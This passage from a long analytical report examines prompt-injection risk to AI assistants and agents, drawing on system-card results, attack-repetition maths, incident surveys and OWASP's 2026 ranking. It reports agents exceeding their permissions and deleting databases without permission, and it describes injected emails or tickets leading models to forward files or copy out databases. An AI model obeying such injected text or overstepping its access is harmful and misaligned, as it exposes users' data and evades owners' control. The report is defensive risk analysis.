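Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, two configurations of one model, followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's most robust so far on the external indirect-injection benchmark. The tests also covered Fable 5.1's fallback to an older model, which users meet in practice. Fable 5.1 has classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests in fields such as cybersecurity, and when one blocks a request, Fable 5.1 can pass the work to Opus 4.8.

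paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a software developer's blog post, points out that every successful attack in the card's own tests ran on that fallback model. A safeguard against one danger had exposed the user to another. It was right for Anthropic to include the fallback in its tests, because a rate for Fable 5.1 alone would have described a product that customers don't always get.

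Attack success rates are also easy to confuse with refusal rates, which measure how often a model turns down a harmful request from its own user. A model can do better on one measure and worse on the other. According to Anthropic, the newer Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of malicious computer-use tasks, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5, although Mythos 5.1 was better at resisting injections on the external benchmark. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests to agents more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this doesn't show how well Astra resists instructions in a stranger's email. An injected instruction can ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a file, that a model would have no reason to refuse if the user had asked.

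All these models have successors or soon will. Anthropic announced the next pair on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card has a section on prompt injection, which is among the topics Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. A company choosing a model should look up the card for the exact version it plans to use. New releases have often improved on earlier ones, but this is not guaranteed, and a product may run on an older model than its name suggests.

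### One attempt and a hundred

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker with 100 tries has about a 63% chance of at least one success. In general, with a chance *p* per attempt and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

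Cutting the success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63% to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts the chance is 63% again. The attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is a serious obstacle if each attempt takes an hour and almost none if a program sends the messages.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The published results for repeated attempts make it possible to check how far the formula goes wrong:

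| Test | Rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts but overstates the risk beyond that, probably because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose that every injection works on one of 100 email assistants and none works on the other 99. One attempt on each assistant succeeds against 1% of them, and 100 attempts on each still succeed against only 1%. Real systems fall between this extreme and full independence between attempts, so the measured rate keeps rising with more attempts, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

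Repeating an attack is also often wasteful because the same model tends to respond the same way to the same text, so 100 copies of one email may be little more likely to succeed than a single copy. Failed attempts can alert somebody, who might then block the sender or fix the flaw before the next try.

An attacker who can see why an attempt failed will change the next one, which can make the fiftieth try much more likely to work than the first. Contestants usually get this feedback, but a criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually doesn't, unless they can practise on their own account with the same product. Many of the products in the earlier sections are open to anyone who pays for a subscription.

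The same dependence exists between victims. Suppose a criminal sends one email to 10,000 people who use the same assistant, and such attacks succeed 1% of the time. Because those assistants share a model and safeguards, wording that fails on one will probably fail on most of the others. The criminal is therefore more likely to steal from almost no one or from a great many people than from about 100, which is the average for a 1% success rate.

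Test rates also count only injections that the model reads. In a real campaign, the email first has to get past a spam filter, and the assistant then has to retrieve it. If only one email in ten reached the model, a 1% success rate in the laboratory would mean one success per 1,000 emails sent. The EchoLeak researchers designed their long email with retrieval in mind.

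## What do organisations report in surveys?

Laboratory tests can't show how many businesses have suffered from prompt injection, but surveys of businesses could reveal incidents that never became public. The results vary widely. In one survey, a fifth of security leaders said their organisation had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent, while in other surveys the share was nearly nine in ten. Most of the surveys also cover AI incidents in general, many of which don't involve injected text.

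### IBM's study of breached organisations

The main source on costs is an annual study of data breaches that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts and IBM sponsors and analyses. The edition that IBM (2026) published in July covers breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of these organisations reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Alston & Bird, a law firm, puts the figure at 21%, up from 13% a year earlier.

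All 602 organisations had suffered a data breach, so 21% is not the rate for organisations in general. IBM's (2025) headline for the previous edition left this out and referred simply to 13% of organisations. The general rate would depend on how many organisations have a breach of this kind in a year. If one in ten did, it would be about 2%. Even that would leave out small incidents, such as an assistant forwarding one confidential email to a stranger. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), the breaches in the latest study involved at least 2,590 records.

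The rise from 13% to 21% is too large to be chance if the two samples were about the same size. Attackers may have become more successful, but organisations also connected much more AI to their systems over the period, and they may have become better at noticing when AI was involved in a breach.

IBM also classes a quarter of malicious breaches as "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation or malware. This figure is easy to confuse with the previous one, but the victims may have had no LLM applications.

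IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) puts the average loss from breaches involving prompt injection at $5.89 million, about 18% more than the $4.99 million average for all breaches. Among attacks on AI, only model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, cost more, at $6.07 million. Security Management mistakenly gives the average for all breaches as $6 million.

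The $5.89 million average may be based on very few cases. About 126 of the 602 organisations reported an attack on AI, but these attacks were of several kinds, and IBM's article and press release don't give the number of prompt injections. If there were only twelve, a single $16 million breach would raise the average to about $5.9 million even if the other eleven cost $5 million each. The figure also covers only injections that were part of a substantial breach, so it doesn't measure the cost of a typical attempt.

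### Surveys about agents

Most of the other surveys are about AI agents, and many of their sponsors sell products for controlling agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, published two of these surveys within days of each other in April 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding agents and managing their logins, commissioned one, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, paid for the other, described in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), and helped to write the questions.

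Four more vendors published their own results. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) has the lowest incident rate of the vendors' surveys. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, and AvePoint (2026), which sells data-governance software, have two of the highest. Proofpoint, the email-security company, asked about AI-related incidents of any kind.

Two surveys come from organisations that are not security vendors. In its July 2026 report, *The agent security gap*, the technology news site VentureBeat is unusually open about the weaknesses of its sample. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) asked specifically about attacks through an application's prompt.

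| Survey | When asked | Sample | What the figure counts | Result | Prompt injection in the main findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Ponemon | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | 602 breached organisations | Attack on AI models or applications | 21% | Average cost only |
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% | No |
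| Cloud Security Alliance, for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% | No |
| NeuralTrust | August–September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" | 19.5% | Yes, but the base is unclear |
| Gravitee | December 2025 | 750 technology executives | Agent-related security or privacy incident, "experienced or suspected", in the past year | 88% | No |
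| AvePoint | Published June 2026 | 750 leaders in data, security or AI | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 88.4% | A similar category |
| Proofpoint | Published April 2026 | 1,453 security professionals | AI-related incident | 42% | No |
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107 organisations with more than 100 employees | Confirmed agent incident, or a near-miss | 18% confirmed, 36% near-miss | No |
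| Gartner | March–May 2025 | 302 security leaders | Attack through an AI application's prompt in the past year | 32% | Yes, this is the whole figure |

The NeuralTrust entry gives the exact question. The other entries follow the publishers' descriptions of their results.

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), research supported by the security company Rubrik, reports that 98% of organisations have already had a "disruptive agent-related incident". Disruption can come from an ordinary malfunction, so this figure is an even weaker guide to how common attacks are.

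### Suspicions, near-misses and accidents

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts as an incident. VentureBeat's headline figure of 54% of enterprises includes near-misses, which the organisations caught before any harm occurred. Near-misses make up two thirds of that figure, and the confirmed rate of 18% is close to NeuralTrust's 19.5%.

Gravitee's 88% includes incidents that firms only suspected. A suspected incident is weaker evidence than a near-miss, because there may have been no problem at all. Gravitee's announcement doesn't separate confirmed incidents from suspected ones, so the confirmed share could be most of the 88% or a small part of it. It is also unclear which respondents the figure covers. The announcement mentions only the 750 executives, but Shadow AI Watch, a small website, reports that the study also surveyed 919 other participants.

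Three surveys found the same figure, 65%, for different things. In the Token Security survey, 65% of organisations reported an agent-related incident. In SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and more than half of those cases were near-misses. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* covers a survey by FusionAuth, which sells login software, in which 65% reported a confirmed incident involving AI and identity and another 23% reported a near-miss.

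The totals also include accidents. Gravitee's examples include agents that acted on outdated information or deleted databases without permission. Claw Times reports that 41% of the organisations with incidents in the Token Security survey described unintended actions in their business processes. The deletion of PocketOS's database would count in surveys like these, and it belongs in a study of tool misuse. But the totals don't show how many incidents involved an attacker, or how many of those involved prompt injection.

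The 78% reported by DigiCert (2026), which sells digital certificates, covers organisations that had experienced AI-related incidents or identified AI-related vulnerabilities. It would therefore include a company that tested its own chatbot, found a weakness and fixed it before anyone could exploit it.

Sponsors sometimes overstate their results. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said their agents exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes, and 8% said this never happened. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, called these violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". He counted every answer other than "never" as routine, including those of the 39% of organisations that fell into neither group.

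### Who answered

The surveys also reached very different organisations. Of NeuralTrust's respondents, 46% had not started using agents, so they could hardly have had an incident with one. If all the incidents occurred in the other 54%, the rate among organisations with at least a pilot project was about 36%, almost double the published figure. NeuralTrust's summary obscures this by reporting that 72% had implemented agents or were scaling them up, when its results put that share at 14%, or 54% with pilots included.

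Organisations with more agents are more likely to report an incident, even if their agents are just as safe. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. An organisation with ten agents has about a 10% chance of at least one incident, and one with 200 has about an 87% chance. Each would answer the survey with a single yes or no. Size may also explain why 63% of organisations with more than 1,000 employees reported incidents or near-misses in VentureBeat's survey, compared with 49% of smaller ones.

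Okta asked individual workers what they had connected, but most of these surveys ask one person to answer for a whole organisation. A security manager may not hear about a mistake that another department corrected quietly. An executive may hear of an incident but not know whether an attacker caused it.

People also choose whether to take part. Those whose company has just had trouble with an agent may be keener to answer, which would raise the reported rate, but companies that had a serious incident may prefer not to discuss it, which would lower it. VentureBeat says its sample is self-selected and should be read as a directional signal. A larger sample wouldn't remove this problem, so AvePoint's 750 responses are not necessarily more representative than VentureBeat's 107.

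The sponsors' interests are another reason for caution. Token Security's product finds unknown agents and tracks who owns them, and a main finding of its survey is that most organisations have agents they didn't know about. AvePoint sells governance tools, and its survey found that organisations planned to invest in third-party governance tools more than in anything else. A sponsor can get a result that suits it without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, defining an incident broadly or putting the largest number in the headline.

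However, commercial interest can't explain the whole spread. NeuralTrust also sells security for agents, yet it published a much lower rate than the others. VentureBeat sells no such product, yet it counted near-misses as incidents in its headline.

### The few figures on prompt injection

In a Gartner survey from spring 2025, 32% of security leaders said their organisation had experienced an attack on an AI application through its prompt. This figure comes closest to a direct measure, but it probably includes failed attempts, and it includes direct injection, such as a customer trying to make a chatbot say something offensive. The survey also predates the large growth in tool use during 2026.

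NeuralTrust asked organisations what types of agent incident they had suffered, and 68% named prompt injection or similar manipulation. It says this is 68% of all 164 respondents, but that can't be right, because that would be about 112 organisations and only about 32 had reported any incident. If the 68% refers to those 32, about 22 organisations, or 13% of the sample, had an incident involving prompt injection.

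In AvePoint's *The State of AI in 2026* (2026), 49.6% reported "manipulation by malicious or untrusted inputs" and 50.1% reported data leakage. The article doesn't specify whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those who had an incident. If the latter, about 44% of all respondents reported manipulation. The category would include indirect injection, but also false information that misled an agent without giving it instructions.

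These results imply that between an eighth and half of the organisations surveyed had encountered prompt injection or something like it. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the results don't show a rising trend, even though the highest figure is also the newest.

Survey figures also depend on respondents recognising an injection. In the Zenity survey, only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. Proofpoint found that only a third of organisations were fully prepared to investigate an AI incident across several systems. Respondents may therefore miss real injections, or mistake a model's own error for one.

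### An official survey for comparison

Britain's official cyber security survey uses much better sampling. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), Ipsos contacted a random sample of businesses, mostly by telephone, and 2,112 took part between August and December 2025. The government weighted the results to represent businesses of all sizes, except sole traders and those with no IT or online presence.

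About 43% of the British businesses had identified a cyber security breach or attack of any kind in the past year, and for most of them this included phishing. Among large businesses the share was 69%. Both rates are well below the 88% that Gravitee and AvePoint reported for agents alone. Only 31% of the British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it, so the 88% figure cannot describe businesses in general. It might still be accurate for large organisations that have many agents and define an incident broadly.

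The difference in reported harm is just as large. Of the British businesses that had a breach or attack, 19% reported a negative outcome. In the Token Security survey, according to The Paypers, no organisation with an agent incident said it had caused no material harm. Agent incidents may be more damaging than a phishing email that nobody answers, or respondents may have used the word "incident" only when something went wrong.

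The official survey also reports much lower costs than IBM's study. Businesses put the median cost of their most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. These are the respondents' own estimates, and they include many attacks that achieved nothing, whereas IBM's study covers only data breaches of some size. IBM's figure of $5.89 million is therefore a poor guide to what an injected email is likely to cost a small business.

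The British survey doesn't count prompt injection separately. The cyber crimes DSIT measures are phishing, ransomware and other malware, denial-of-service attacks, online takeovers and unauthorised access to data. A business that lost files through an injected email might report unauthorised access, and the published results wouldn't show that the attack had used an AI assistant. DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey Report* covers how businesses use and secure AI, but has no chapter on incidents. Britain therefore has no official estimate of how many businesses prompt injection has affected.

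Adding a question to the official survey would help, but perhaps not much at first. DSIT warns that businesses can report only what they detect. About 97% of British businesses with employees have fewer than 50, so the survey also provides limited information about sophisticated attacks on large companies, which run the most agents.

### Weak access control and poor visibility

Survey results are much more consistent on how organisations manage their AI. In IBM's study, only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. NeuralTrust found that 38% limited each agent's access according to its role. In VentureBeat's sample, 32% gave every agent its own login with limited permissions, while 69% had at least some agents sharing credentials.

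An agent with a shared key can do everything the key allows, including things meant for other agents. After an incident, investigators may be unable to tell from the records which agent used the key. Only 30% of the organisations VentureBeat surveyed isolated their highest-risk agents in sandboxes (20% of large organisations and 35% of smaller ones).

Many organisations also rely on people to stop an agent that goes beyond its task. In the Token Security survey, as reported by The Paypers, 38% required human approval when an agent exceeded its scope, and 24% required a log entry, which can help explain a theft but can't prevent it. Only 11% blocked the action automatically.

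Many organisations don't know which agents they have. In the Token Security survey, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, although 68% expressed high confidence in their visibility. In AvePoint's survey, 21.1% didn't know whether employees were using unapproved tools to build agents. Only 15% of organisations had a defined owner for more than three quarters of their agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the full report of the Zenity survey.

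Only 21% of the organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring old agents. An unused agent may still have a working login, and if it continues to read a mailbox or a web page, an attacker can still send it text.

Gravitee found that organisations didn't actively monitor or secure 47% of their agents. From this it calculated that 1.5 million agents at large British and American firms were "at risk of going rogue". That overstates the risk, because an unmonitored agent may be working properly. But the figure does suggest that owners might not notice for some time if one of these agents began sending files to a stranger. In the Zenity survey, 58% of organisations took five hours or longer to detect and respond to incidents.

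These findings deserve more trust than the incident rates. Security managers can more easily say whether agents share passwords than whether an attacker manipulated one months earlier, and they have little reason to exaggerate their organisation's failings. VentureBeat's results also broadly agree with the vendors'. The exact percentages remain doubtful because the samples are self-selected, and some of the evidence is ambiguous. For example, an organisation may discover an unknown agent because its monitoring has improved.

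### Do better controls go with fewer incidents?

Among the organisations in IBM's study that reported an attack on their AI, 92% lacked proper access controls for it, compared with 97% the year before. This is weaker evidence that access controls work than it sounds, because 60% of the whole sample didn't use them either. If the 92% and 60% figures refer to the same controls, about 32% of the organisations without controls reported an attack on their AI, compared with about 4% of those with them.

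The real gap is probably smaller, because respondents judged whether their controls were "proper" after a breach, and few people would call controls that had just failed adequate.

In a similar comparison, VentureBeat found that 47 of the 74 organisations where agents shared credentials (63.5%) had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own login (40.9%). VentureBeat cautions that this doesn't prove causation but says that a gap of 23 points "suggests significance". With only 22 organisations in the second group, the margin of error on the gap is also about 23 points, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

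Proofpoint's figures, by contrast, suggest that incidents were more common at organisations with AI security controls. Half of these organisations had a confirmed or suspected incident, while Expert Insights' *AI-Era Threats Spread Beyond Email Into SaaS, Collaboration Apps, and AI Assistants* (2026) gives 42% for all respondents. If both figures count the same incidents, the rate among organisations without controls must have been below 42%. The controls are unlikely to have caused the extra incidents. Organisations with controls may detect more incidents or use more AI, and some probably bought the controls because of an incident.

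The same explanations could apply to FusionAuth's finding that the organisations that feel best prepared suffer the most incidents. AvePoint also describes confidence as misplaced, because 72% of its "very confident" respondents had experienced unauthorised access involving AI, but the rate was 62% among the "extremely confident". AvePoint's announcement gives no rate for less confident respondents, so readers can't tell whether confident organisations did better or worse than the rest. To learn whether a control prevents incidents, researchers would need to follow the same organisations before and after they introduced it, and check that the organisations hadn't just become better at noticing attacks.

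## Why do experts rank prompt injection first when incident records show few cases?

Security practitioners have ranked prompt injection first in every edition of OWASP's list of risks to LLM applications. For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked their vote against records of real cases for the first time. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on those records alone.

### How OWASP built the 2026 list

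ReversingLabs, a software-security company, gives the fullest account of the method. The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, programs that assigned each record to a category. About 86% of the records (6,639) had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that in three years this was the first time the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

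The practitioners' vote still counted for three quarters of the result and the records for one quarter. The project leaders said they chose this split because the list is meant to express a consensus and because one unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgement of hundreds of people. Even at one quarter, the records can move an entry up or down when they differ widely from the vote.

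| Risk | 2025 | 2026 | How the vote compared with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the records |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use and cost) | 10 | 6 | |
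| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the records |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | |

The most important change in the ranking was to excessive agency. In both the vote and the incident records, agents with too much access stood out as a place where damage occurs. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to the text of this entry and concludes that a danger already described had started to appear in practice. Larry Maccherone, a software founder whom ReversingLabs interviewed, disagrees with the new rank, arguing that restricting agents also limits their ability to find and repair their own security gaps.

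OWASP must have sorted the records into more than ten categories, since otherwise none could fall outside the top ten. Respan reports that OWASP considered several narrower categories but merged them into existing ones, and that attacks hidden in images and audio became part of prompt injection. If the classifiers counted those attacks separately, the published comparison slightly understates prompt injection's share of the records.

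OWASP can't have combined the vote with the records by simply averaging the ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the records, so with weights of 75% for the vote and 25% for the records, it would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). A risk that came second in both would have scored 2 and finished ahead of it. OWASP may instead have taken account of how large prompt injection's lead in the vote was. Its first place therefore depends on how strongly voters felt and gets no support from the records.

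### Defences that stop attacks

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In its report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP writes that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count is low because careful organisations spend money on protection, and it understates the danger.

Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's safeguards stopped most browser attacks in its tests, and models rarely follow the injections that researchers have collected from real websites. Check Point Research's figures suggest that applications in use receive a steady flow of malicious prompts, most of which presumably achieve nothing.

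One problem with this explanation is that many of OWASP's records describe flaws, which researchers can report even when attacks are blocked. Microsoft defended Copilot in several ways, but researchers still found enough flaws to add a series of CVEs to those databases.

Organisations that work hard to prevent injection also seem to be a minority. Most of the breached organisations in IBM's study did not even use access controls on their AI. If good defences explained the low count, the records should show many cases at organisations without them. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that risk ranks high in both the vote and the records.

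Wilson's own remarks are hard to reconcile with the theory. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. He could reply that the protection comes from limits on what the model can do, which work even when it fails to detect an attack. But the surveys found that many organisations lack those limits.

The theory is also hard to refute with the data OWASP used to propose it. A low count fits the idea that defences are working, and a high count would have justified first place directly. Misinformation, by contrast, was common in the records but low in the vote, and OWASP's report, as quoted by Invicti, concludes that the failure happens "more often than the vote assumes". In both cases, OWASP trusts whichever source suggests the greater risk. Both judgements could be correct, but someone who reasons this way will never lower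 their estimate of a risk.

Other data could count against OWASP's explanation:

- **Blocked attempts.** If defences keep the count low, they must be stopping many deliberate attacks. Companies could have people review a random sample of what their filters block. If nearly all of it turned out to be false alarms, pranks and notices to web scrapers, the defences would have little to take credit for.
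- **Poorly defended organisations.** Researchers could compare organisations that run similar agents and keep equally good logs but differ in their defences. OWASP's theory predicts more successful injections where defences are weak. Finding no difference would be evidence against it.
- **Decoys.** Security researchers often leave fake servers online to see who attacks them. They could do the same with email assistants that have weak defences, real-looking mailboxes and worthless secrets. If hardly anyone tried to steal the secrets over a year, a lack of attackers would be a better explanation for the low count.

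### Attacks that nobody notices or reports

Successful injections may be missing from the records because the victims don't know about them. When an attacker steals an email by copying it, the original stays in the owner's mailbox. Few respondents to the Zenity survey were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents.

Organisations that notice an attack may have no duty to report it. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) describes a European law, the Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting rules began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must warn the national response team within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. But the law covers products, not how customers set them up. If a company gave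 an email assistant more access than it needed and an attacker exploited this, the assistant's maker might have no vulnerability to report. The rules also took effect too late to influence OWASP's list, published in August.

The few surveys that covered prompt injection give this explanation some support. Respondents reported far more cases than public lists of incidents would suggest, though these may include failed attempts.

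Poor detection would also lower the count for every other kind of quiet data theft, including stolen passwords and leaky databases, so it can explain prompt injection's low position only if injections are harder to notice than other attacks. That is plausible for theft, because an assistant that reads and sends mail all day looks much the same when it is working for an attacker. It is much less plausible for attacks that delete files or spend money. Victims usually notice those, yet public reports contain few confirmed cases caused by injected text.

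### Fixes that never get a CVE

OWASP drew on vulnerability databases, so its count probably omits flaws that were never recorded in one. Vendors can repair online services without publishing a CVE, and some don't treat a successful injection as a flaw.

Many prompt injection flaws are probably missing from the records because vendors have less reason to consider them vulnerabilities. When a model obeys an instruction in an email, there may be no faulty line of code to point to.

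However, missing CVEs can't explain the whole gap. A confident wrong answer rarely gets a CVE either, yet misinformation came near the top of the records. Those cases presumably came mostly from the database of AI harms, which doesn't depend on vendors assigning a CVE number. An injection that caused visible harm could have entered OWASP's count the same way. The lack of CVEs is therefore a better explanation for why the records show few injection flaws than for why they show few people harmed by injections.

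### Cases filed under their result

Prompt injection is a way into a system, while several other entries on OWASP's list describe what happens afterwards. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blogger's guide to the list, describes a diagram in OWASP's report that arranges the ten risks in rings. Entry routes are on the outside, risks that amplify an attack, such as excessive agency, are in the middle, and final effects are at the centre. A single attack can pass through all three rings.

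Suppose an email containing injected instructions makes an assistant forward a customer list, which it can do only because it has permission to send mail. This incident involves prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. If a classifier must pick one category per record and the short description mentions only the leaked list, it will probably choose disclosure. Excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure, the two categories that would gain from such choices, ranked high in both the vote and the records.

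OWASP's examples show how easily this could happen. In one from the prompt injection entry, quoted in the Japanese column, text in a support ticket makes an LLM use its high-level access to copy out a database. This is essentially the Supabase demonstration, and a reader could just as reasonably classify it as excessive agency.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, handles the overlap differently by letting its compilers give one case several OWASP categories. But its field for the method of attack offers both "prompt-injection" and "data-exfiltration" as options. Since the first can cause the second, two careful people could fill in the field differently for the same event. The dataset also counts published vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as incidents, so it is no better than OWASP's collection for counting victims.

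This explanation is the easiest to test. Two people could read a random sample of OWASP's 6,639 classified records without seeing the assigned categories, and note separately how each case began and how it ended. If many cases that ended in disclosure began with injected text, OWASP's count of prompt injection cases is too low.

Such a review would probably find some, but is unlikely to find many hidden victims. Of the seven incidents described earlier that have a published measure of harm, only the unauthorised Cline release probably began with an injection, and relabelling would not change the other six. Relabelling could make more difference among records of flaws, where researchers often use an injection to reach an older weakness.

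### Easier ways in

Attackers may also have little need for prompt injection. The telecommunications company Verizon publishes an annual study of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its announcement of the results, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, which overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years. Third parties, such as suppliers, were involved in 48% of breaches, a figure that overlaps with the 31% because it includes breaches regardless of how the attacker got in.

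The announcement reports that attackers use AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months, and that employees who use unapproved AI tools are now the third most common source of accidental data leaks. It does not mention prompt injection as a way attackers break into systems.

Some breaches may have begun with prompt injection even though Verizon's main findings don't mention it. If one breach in a thousand had begun that way, there would have been about 22, too few to feature among the main findings. Some cases could also have been counted under other causes. An attack through a flaw like EchoLeak would count as exploiting a software vulnerability, and an attack that used an injection to steal a publishing key and then logged in with it might count as stolen credentials. The data are also from 2025, before most of the growth in tool calls that the Agentic AI Foundation reported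 for 2026. Verizon's results still make it unlikely that prompt injection was a leading cause of known breaches in 2025, because the main findings would probably have included a cause about as common as stolen passwords.

Attackers have good reasons to keep using older methods. A criminal with a working exploit for a common server can run it against thousands of companies and see at once which ones are vulnerable. An injected email works only if the recipient has an AI assistant, the assistant retrieves the message, the model follows its instructions, and a tool can carry them out. Proofpoint pointed out that people also remain easy to deceive. Verizon found that fake text messages and voice calls succeeded 40% more often than phishing emails.

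If this is right, OWASP's explanation is at least partly wrong, because defences can't stop attacks that nobody attempts. Both explanations could still apply in different places. For example, a bank's public chatbot may block many attempts every day while nobody tries to manipulate a small firm's email assistant.

This explanation has the best evidence of the six for the period up to early 2026. Web scans found that most planted injections were defensive, promotional or frivolous, and criminals are known to be succeeding by other means. This explanation is also the most likely to go out of date, because more assistants now have access to mailboxes and payments, which raises the reward for manipulating them. Criminals can already buy tools to do this.

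### Familiarity

The voters may be overrating a danger they know well. Prompt injection is the oldest and best-known security flaw specific to LLMs, and it is easy to demonstrate. Each new group of voters also knows that prompt injection came first last time. Practitioners who spend their days thinking about attackers might pay less attention to harm that needs no attacker, which would explain why they put misinformation so low. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, says the vote measures what practitioners worry about and focus on, while the incident data measures what has caused harm.

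Some people involved in the list also have a commercial interest in the subject. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and Constantin advises readers to keep both of Wilson's roles in mind. Several of the project's sponsors sell protection for agents. This gives them a reason to emphasise AI risks in general, but not obviously to rank prompt injection above excessive agency, which their products also address.

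The vote is worth taking seriously. The practitioners largely agreed with the records about sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, so they aren't poor judges of every risk. Some of them investigate breaches or test private systems under confidentiality agreements, and will have seen cases that aren't in any public database. They were also ranking risks, which depend on how much harm an event could do and how likely it is to become more common, as well as how often it has happened. Prompt injection has no complete fix, and the software it affects is rapidly gaining access to email and money, so it can reasonably rank first even if it has caused few known losses.

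The OWASP list does not rank its entries by frequency. OWASP (2026) says the new edition draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", so a reader could easily assume that the top entry caused the most of them.

### What random web pages would produce

Figures from the open web give a rough idea of how many cases ordinary browsing should produce. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about 8 pages per million. At that rate, an application that reads 100,000 random pages a day would encounter 0.8 injected pages a day, or roughly one every 30 hours. If its model followed 1% of those injections, it would follow one about every four months.

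Most of those injections would not be malicious. The study's breakdown by purpose gives an approximate rate for each kind, if the same proportions hold for random pages:

| Kind of injection | Share of injections found | Application meets one every | Application follows one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 30 hours | 4 months |
| Promotion of a product, website or person | 10% | 12 days | 3½ years |
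| Theft of secrets or an injected command, such as erasing a database | 1% | 16 weeks | 31 years |

The 1% compliance rate is an assumption. In the researchers' tests on web pages converted to plain text, models followed 3.9% of injections, which would shorten the four months to about one. Even if a model complies, an instruction to erase a database has no effect in an application without one.

These numbers make the short list of public incidents less surprising. A thousand such applications would together follow about eight injections a day, but most of these would only spoil a summary or add unwanted praise for a product, which nobody would report to a vulnerability database. The applications would follow an injection that attempts theft or destruction about once every 11 days, and many of those attempts would fail because the application lacked a suitable tool.

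Real agents, however, find pages through search results, which the criminals that Zscaler described had manipulated. An agent looking for help with a coding error could therefore meet a malicious page far more often than it would by reading pages at random.

The calculation is even less informative about targeted attacks, because an attacker who knows where to send an injection doesn't have to wait for the application to find it. Ten emails to one company's assistant deliver as many injections as the application in the example would find in 1.2 million random web pages, which would take it 12 days to read. All ten would be malicious. The attacker could also tailor them to that product, so the assumed 1% compliance rate could be far too low.

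The attacker would also choose a target worth attacking, such as an assistant that can read contracts or approve payments. A company's risk depends on whether somebody wants its data and can reach its assistant, and counting injected pages on the public web does almost nothing to help estimate either.

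## What reduces the risk in deployed applications?

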